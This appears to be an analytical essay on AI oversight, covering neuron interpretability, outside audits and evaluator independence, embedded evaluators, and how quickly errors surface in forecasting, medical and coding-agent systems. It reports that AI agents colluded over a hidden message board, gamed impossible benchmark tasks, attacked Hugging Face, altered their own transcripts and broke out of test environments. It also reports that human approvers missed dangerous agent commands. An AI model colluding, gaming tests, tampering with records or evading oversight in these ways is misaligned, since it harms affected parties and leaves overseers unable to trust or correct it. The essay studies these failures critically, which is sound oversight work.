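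### The case that neurons are easier to understand

Some researchers now think the field was too pessimistic about individual neurons. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how understandable neurons in a small language model were on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata describes both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that neurons look much more interpretable with better tools and newer models. He started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

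Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weights language model, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks an apparent mixture of unrelated concepts is often one concept that has branched out. For example, during training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

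He also revisits an image-recognition network that had helped convince researchers, including him, that networks pack unrelated concepts together (superposition). Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. After ordinary design improvements that left its size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% of them were interpretable. If superposition simply resulted from having too few neurons, these improvements should not have helped so much.

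A second Goodfire study supports the same conclusion. When its researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations, prediction error rose by only 2.9%, according to the blogger testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. They also found that most neurons were active in only one kind of context and for one reason. Because both studies come from Goodfire, the second is not fully independent support for the first.

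The 90% figure is a rough estimate from preliminary work, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations a researcher counts and what qualifies as one job. He calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. Even on his figures, a network with a million neurons would have 40,000 to 80,000 halves that nobody understands yet, and a rare fault could involve some of them.

A bigger question is how much an overseer gains from knowing what each neuron does. The blogger testingthewaters welcomes the new results but compares them with interpretability's original aims, which included predicting harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it. Researchers label a neuron based on the text they observed it on, and the model may later receive quite different input.

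Labelled neurons would still make investigations easier. If a hospital's model gave a strange answer, an engineer could see which concepts were active and test whether changing one changed the answer. Predicting the next strange answer requires understanding how large numbers of neurons act together. Cammarata is optimistic about gaining that understanding because researchers can now study the network directly, without first building a second model to untangle it. Turner and colleagues' argument suggests that this could remain hard even if every neuron had a clear label. Neither side has yet explained a large model completely enough to settle the disagreement.

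## Audits of AI companies in practice

When outsiders examine a real AI company, the company usually decides what they can see, whereas researchers decided this in the audit experiments. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Brundage and colleagues add that companies usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

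### The investigation at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 is an exception, because the investigators published its terms in detail. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark of hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report.

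They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had set up a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Perhaps a third of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they carried out the attack mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored.

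OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

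OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. According to a statement at the top of the public report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Without that statement, readers could not judge how much important information the redactions had removed.

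### What extra visits changed

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them more data.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | How complete the data were |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% of the relevant activity, as OpenAI later calculated |
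| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of the message board activity |

If the investigation had ended after the second visit, its conclusions would have rested on less than a third of the activity. The investigators would also have missed the third visit's finding that the agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations they found were small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI deserves credit for offering the extra visits, but it could have declined to, and then nobody outside the company would have known what was missing.

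To check the final set of transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that sent each one. They found a likely sender for 99. By the same mathematics as the rule of three, one miss in 100 gives 95% confidence that agents outside the set sent less than about 4.7% of the messages. This check is a much better basis for trust than OpenAI's assurance that the data were complete.

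However, the investigators had delegated the search for senders, along with most of their other analysis, to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of Sol. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators spot-checked but often had to take on trust. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

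Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. They thought a competent person with enough time would have made fewer errors. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and no team of three could have read them in six days.

They still considered the exercise very valuable. OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, let them question nine of its researchers, and shared over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted. They thought this set an excellent precedent. Their main findings seem well supported, because they could match messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that sent and read them. Their accounts of particular agents' motives are less certain, since many came from Sol's summaries.

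### The case against voluntary investigations

Critics object more to the investigators' dependence on OpenAI's permission than to their work. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, pointed out that no American government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and that can work with outside experts such as METR.

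METR has asked for more access than it got at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and made it unavailable even to its own researchers. The terms of their investigation also excluded the role of training. They could therefore describe what the agents did much better than they could explain why OpenAI had ended up with agents that behaved this way.

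Relying on permission can also affect what investigators write. METR needs good relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this influenced some of their judgements during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages were affected.

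OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But the METR and Redwood investigators did not see the report before publication and had not agreed to confirm its claims. Their investigation is not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### Levels of assurance

Readers could more easily avoid such mistakes if audits came with a standard label for how much they establish. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

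| Level | Status when proposed | What a reader could reasonably believe |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and a suggested baseline for all frontier developers | The system had the properties reported, provided the company's information was accurate |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Auditors had also examined risks across the company and relied less on its statements |
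| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Auditors had taken still less on trust, but could not rule out serious deception |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company had not deceived the auditors about anything that would materially change their conclusions |

An audit's AAL describes how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is, though buyers could easily confuse the two. An AAL-2 audit could find terrible security, and a company with excellent security might have had only an AAL-1 audit.

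The OpenAI investigation does not fit neatly into the scheme. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to evaluate a company's safety practices, which the investigators had agreed not to do. They had unusually deep access to raw transcripts, but OpenAI extracted the data for them, and they could not search its systems themselves. The investigation probably provides stronger evidence of what the agents did than a typical AAL-1 audit would, but it offers no assurance at any level about OpenAI's safety as a company.

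Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A hospital buying a product built on an audited model should ask which version the auditors examined and whether the vendor still uses it.

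### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

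Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors missed nearly nine in ten violators. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

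The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy for AI. An inspector can put a second probe in a chimney, but nobody can easily measure how many dangerous behaviours an auditor of a language model has missed. A regulator could instead test auditors on models with planted faults, if the auditors could not tell these models from ordinary ones.

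The experiment does show how badly audits can go wrong when a company picks and pays its own auditor. The same problem arises when bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Suppose five auditors would catch 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of serious faults. Audits would miss 30% of the faults on average if a regulator assigned the auditors at random, but 50% if every company hired the most lenient one, even though no auditor had lied or lowered its standards.

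Anthropic proposed a remedy for this in June 2026. Under its plan for federal regulation, leading developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, according to The Decoder. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms for the same purpose, along with waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

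Some evaluators already refuse payment from the companies they evaluate, as METR did at OpenAI. AVERI, the nonprofit where Brundage works, took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI does not accept cash from frontier AI companies or their executives.

Evaluators who refuse payment can still have conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published independence rules for its field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these rules have large gaps. The rules on employment do not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, so an evaluator could be considering a well-paid job at the company she is evaluating. The rules also cannot stop a company from hinting that a critical evaluator will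 not be invited back.

Bak-Coleman (2026) traced ties between the forum's members and the AI industry in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The ties ran through donors and through staff who had moved from one to the other. They are a good reason to ask for disclosure, but they do not show that any evaluator has softened a finding. The field is small, so people who know enough to examine a frontier model have often worked for a company that builds such models. METR has also published unwelcome findings, including 44 incidents in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

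Calls for more auditing deserve similar scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, recommend an accreditation programme for auditors. Accreditation could keep out incompetent auditors, but it would also tend to raise demand for established ones and make it harder for new ones to compete. The proposal may still be right, but it would be more convincing if accreditation depended on how many known faults an auditor could find rather than on its staff's qualifications.

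### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). These "embedded evaluators" would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whatever other companies did.

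The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. An evaluator inside the company might have noticed and raised the alarm. But OpenAI's own staff had at least as much access, and the attack still happened. Apollo evaluates AI models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself.

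Amodei compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The comparison leaves out that a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, and that the bank cannot ask her to leave because it dislikes her findings. An evaluator embedded under a voluntary arrangement has neither those powers nor that security. This makes Bak-Coleman's point about future access more serious, since an embedded team has more to lose than someone visiting for two days.

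Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly that the AI industry should not be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's plan is not purely self-regulation, because he asks governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, but each company sets its own terms until governments act.

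In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Under Anthropic's conditions for independence, evaluators must hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

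In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. He hopes they are a pilot for something stronger. An overseer who knew only that both companies had "embedded evaluators" would miss this difference.

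*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no other significant business with the company. It also recommends that no payment depend on what evaluators find, and that companies embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. Editorial control might be hard to reconcile with a company's power to redact. A reasonable compromise would be for evaluators to state, as Wijk and colleagues did, whether a redaction removed anything important.

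Even a fully independent evaluator may have little effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Apollo suggests that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. This would help readers, because evaluators can test a claim like "our monitoring covers every internal use of the model" but not one like "we take safety seriously".

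Embedded evaluators seem worth having on these terms, mainly because they can see problems before a model is finished. They are weaker than inspectors with legal powers, but companies may be tempted to present the two as equivalent.

### What companies have to do

American companies' main national commitments on auditing are still voluntary. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the administration met six of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each promised to set up a model-safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and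 aim to have an independent board committee at each company review compliance by the same date.

Four weeks is too short to examine a company with thousands of staff, so a company that meets the deadline will have shown only that it has signed a contract with an auditor. The agreement also lets companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An overseer should wait for the first audit reports and check what access the auditors had before counting the agreement as evidence that a model is safe.

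Illinois is the first American state to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This legal duty prevents a developer from simply canceling an audit it expects to fail, but the auditors may still miss problems. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

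One of these pitfalls is that the science may not be ready. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about evaluators' methods as well as their independence. In the British auditing game, specialists misclassified most of the models they examined. If a law required auditors to answer yes or no using today's methods, some would probably give an answer they could not justify.

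### Whether a safety reputation can replace checks

Thorough audits are rare, so a buyer might rely on a developer's reputation for taking safety seriously. Anthropic has perhaps the strongest such reputation among the leading developers, but experts disagree sharply about whether the company deserves it.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to unilaterally pause development. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026).

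Anthropic holds that powerful AI will be built anyway and that its risks depend heavily on who builds it and how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. He had already acknowledged in September that Anthropic had experienced incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe.

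The signatories' fame should not settle the matter, since Pearl's Turing Award does not show that he has inspected Anthropic's safeguards. The parts of the statement that anyone can check, such as the abandoned commitment, are more useful. Similarly, the six-week delay is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than its descriptions of its own values, because the company gives something up by delaying. Neither fact shows how often a particular model will fail.

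Buyers can still learn something from a company's safety reputation. A company that cares about safety will probably look harder for faults and report more of them, so a buyer who counted published incidents might wrongly choose a company that never looks. But a reputation is based on a company's past, and the February decision shows that a company can change its commitments while buyers are still relying on them.

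Anthropic says it works with METR because it cannot publish all the information relevant to safety, and wants evaluators to see that information and report their conclusions. This means it is not asking outsiders to rely on its reputation alone. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) offers a general reason for this approach. Drawing on theories of democracy, it argues that people can have well-placed trust in an institution when its rules assume that the people in charge may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Courts and elections work this way, since they do not depend on officials being good.

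Laux's principles include giving overseers limited terms, having them decide in groups, and making them justify their decisions. He developed them mainly for public institutions, but they could apply to AI auditors too. A regulator could replace an embedded team every two years, before it grew too close to the company, and have a second team review its main conclusions. New teams would need time to learn the company's systems, so the regulator would have to stagger the replacements. The same rules should apply to all developers, whatever their safety reputation, because a good reputation may be out of date by the time a model fails.

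## Opaque systems in daily use, with and without feedback

Overseers need audits and reputations less when they can see for themselves how often a system is wrong. Errors in some AI systems in daily use become apparent within days, but in others they can go unnoticed for years.

| System | When an error comes to light | How clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecast | 12 hours to 5 days | Anyone can see where the storm went |
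| AI-supported breast screening | Up to two years, or longer | A missed cancer may appear between screenings |
| Sepsis alert | Hours or days | Treatment can hide whether an alert was right |
| Polyp detection in colonoscopy | Years, or never | A missed polyp leaves no trace unless it grows |
| Coding agent's commands | At once, or never | Deleted files are obvious, leaked data may not be |
| AI-written code | Days to years | A crash is obvious, but code that is hard to maintain is not |

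### Scoring a hurricane forecast

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Each forecast predicts the position of the storm's centre and its wind strength at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. The centre's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains the scoring. After a storm, staff reconstruct its actual path, called the "best track". The track error is the distance between the predicted position and the best-track position at the same hour. The intensity error is the difference in wind speed.

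Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the centre also calculates a skill score:

skill (%) = 100 × (*b* − *f*)/*b*

Here *f* is the forecast's error and *b* is the error of a crude baseline, which uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but nothing about the current atmosphere. In 2025, official Atlantic forecasts for 48 hours ahead were off by 53 nautical miles on average and had a skill of 72%, which implies that the baseline was off by about 190. When the centre compares models, it counts only cases where all of them made a forecast, so a developer cannot improve a model's score by skipping difficult storms.

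The centre began using AI models in its operations in June 2025. Google DeepMind trained one of them on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The company's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. That is a developer's claim about storms from 2023 and 2024, but the model also ranked among the best in the centre's own scores for 2025. Its track forecasts were slightly better than the official ones up to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and better from 48 to 120 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific.

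The model did even better in partial results for 2026. Up to 6 September, its track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, and it roughly matched them on intensity, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Nearly all the strong storms in these results were in the Pacific, because the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year came in October. The centre published its 2025 scores in March 2026, so its full 2026 scores are probably some months away.

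James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, compiled the 2026 figures. He also co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the model, as did Cangialosi and Martinez. This would be a serious conflict of interest in an audit of an AI company, but it matters much less here because other people can measure the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions.

Public scores also let outsiders check the centre's own claims. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. The centre's report for 2025 shows that the official track forecast was not more skilful than DeepMind's at several lead times.

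### Relying on a model that forecasters cannot explain

Nobody fully understands why DeepMind's model works so well. Meteorologists had thought that accurate intensity forecasts required very fine detail, but the model divides the world into squares 28 kilometres across. Google DeepMind calls the model's success at this resolution an open research question. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told Meszaros (*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026) that not knowing why the model is right makes forecasters a little uncomfortable.

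They can still rely on it because its errors show up quickly, clearly and often. A bad 24-hour forecast is obvious the next day, and the centre could compare the models on each of the 538 forecasts it issued for the two oceans in 2025. The scores also show each model's weaknesses. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple baseline. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026.

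Forecasters also blend several models, including traditional ones that solve the equations governing the atmosphere. AI and traditional models tend to make different errors, so a large disagreement between them is a useful warning. In October 2026, DeepMind's model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit the Florida Panhandle, while traditional models at first showed it heading towards Louisiana. However, the centre's blended forecast was better at predicting the storm's strength.

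The forecasters add stability too. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its predictions swung between runs, while the official forecast shifted gradually. People deciding whether to evacuate need a forecast that doesn't change direction every six hours, and Local 10 reports that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for this. Its forecasters may be doing their job well even when the model has a smaller average error.

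The biggest risk is a storm unlike any in the training data. In 2025 Sun and colleagues tested this by training an AI weather model on data without the strongest cyclones. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), the model could not then forecast Category 5 storms, the most powerful kind. DeepMind's training data do include such storms, and its model helped forecasters predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm that struck Jamaica in 2025. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models, two of them from DeepMind, on 178 cyclones and found that the models in operational use improved on conventional forecasts in several respects.

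These results do not establish how well the model would forecast a storm stronger or stranger than any on record. Good seasons are limited evidence, because forecasts for the same storm tend to be right or wrong together. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports 10 named storms in the Atlantic in 2026, and Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) reports 20 in the eastern Pacific. If one storm in 50 were of a kind the model handled badly, there would be a 55% chance that those 30 storms included none of that kind.

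Traditional models should forecast an unprecedented storm better than AI does, since they are based on laws of physics that would still apply. But forecasters may have learned to discount those models by then. One of the centre's main blending tools weights models by past performance, so years of success would give the AI more influence over the forecast for a storm it gets wrong.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

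Errors in cancer screening take much longer to appear. A radiologist who misses a tumour may learn of it only when the patient finds a lump a year later, or never. An "interval cancer" is a cancer that appears between a clear screening and the next one.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results of a Swedish trial. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

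| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if the rate was no more than 20% higher, and the upper end of the confidence interval was just below that limit. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference could be due to chance. But AI also reduced the radiologists' workload, so AI-supported screening would still be useful if it were only as good as screening without AI.

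The improvement in cancers caught needs careful interpretation, although it looks more impressive. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that about 82 interval cancers appeared later in the AI group and 93 in the other. So screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have surfaced after that, and some might never have harmed the patient.

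No radiologist could have learned this from experience, because one who screened 5,000 women a year would expect about nine interval cancers without AI and eight with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The trial could measure the difference because it included so many women, and because random assignment meant that the two groups differed only by chance in age, health and other characteristics. But the screening took less than two years, so the trial cannot show whether radiologists become less careful after a decade with the system.

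### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals widely adopted a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of health-record software, before it had undergone a thorough independent test. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using it. According to Epic, the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked patients by risk, was between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the results for every 1,000 stays were roughly:

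| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 22 | 159 |
| Model raised no alert | 44 | 775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and seven out of eight alerts were false. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

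Staff could see false alarms much more easily than missed cases. When a patient without an alert became septic, a doctor usually diagnosed and treated the sepsis, and nobody had to record that the model had missed it. Epic also kept the model's details secret, and hospitals had no shared record of accuracy like the hurricane centre's. A single hospital could still have checked the model as Wong and colleagues did, since it had both the scores and the patients' records.

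Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing the definition of sepsis onset and recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. In 2024 another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues, found another problem with how people had measured such models. When the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

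A score of 53% is barely better than tossing a coin. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. Predictions based on those signs are useless as early warnings, though they look excellent in a test that ignores timing. The study seems to concern the original model, so it does not show how good the revised model is. A hospital using the revised model could find out by saving every score with its time and counting only those from before anyone ordered tests or treatment.

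### Doctors who became used to AI

Using a system every day can also lead the people who oversee it to check it less, either because they have learned that it is reliable or because they have stopped paying attention. These two cases can look the same in the records.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported worrying results from four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after.

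| Period | AI used? | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

When doctors worked without AI, their detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). They may have lost skill or vigilance if they had come to expect the computer to point out growths. Earned trust in the AI cannot explain the fall, because the AI was switched off. Inexperience doesn't explain it either, since all 19 doctors had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies.

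But we cannot conclude from these data that the AI caused the fall. Once the AI arrived, the clinics randomly assigned patients to colonoscopies with or without it, but they could not randomly assign patients to the period before or after. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed. Even with AI, the detection rate was lower than it had been without AI a few months earlier, so either the doctors lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed.

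A better study would randomly assign clinics to work with or without AI, then test all the doctors without it. The hurricane centre already uses a simpler safeguard, scoring its forecasters and their models separately every year. A clinic could do something similar by keeping a random share of colonoscopies free of AI and tracking the detection rate in each group.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

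Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action by default. Users could switch this off, and experienced users did so more often. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes data Anthropic published in February 2026. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to the wiki jc-aiwiki. The most experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users.

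This pattern is consistent with earned trust. Experienced users may have stopped approving each small step and started watching for signs of trouble instead. But they may also have interrupted more because they gave Claude harder tasks. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) repeats Anthropic's caution that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste. Users who had bad experiences probably also gave up long before their 750th session, which would leave the satisfied ones. Above all, the data do not show how many harmful actions users failed to stop, so readers can't tell from them whether Claude had earned users' trust or users had become less vigilant.

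Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate isn't alarming by itself. To test whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

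The right answer was known here, so the low rate is good evidence of poor vigilance. The decline during a session is less certain because, unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous request appeared, people who click through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests before seeing it. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than real developers.

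Anthropic was using these results to promote "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most requests for permission. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Adding the human testers would have raised this to only 89.6%, because they refused six commands that the check allowed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

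People do scrutinise some requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted something different, but it suggests that the user read the plan. Overseers might get better checking by asking people fewer, more important questions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

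### Reviewing twice as much code

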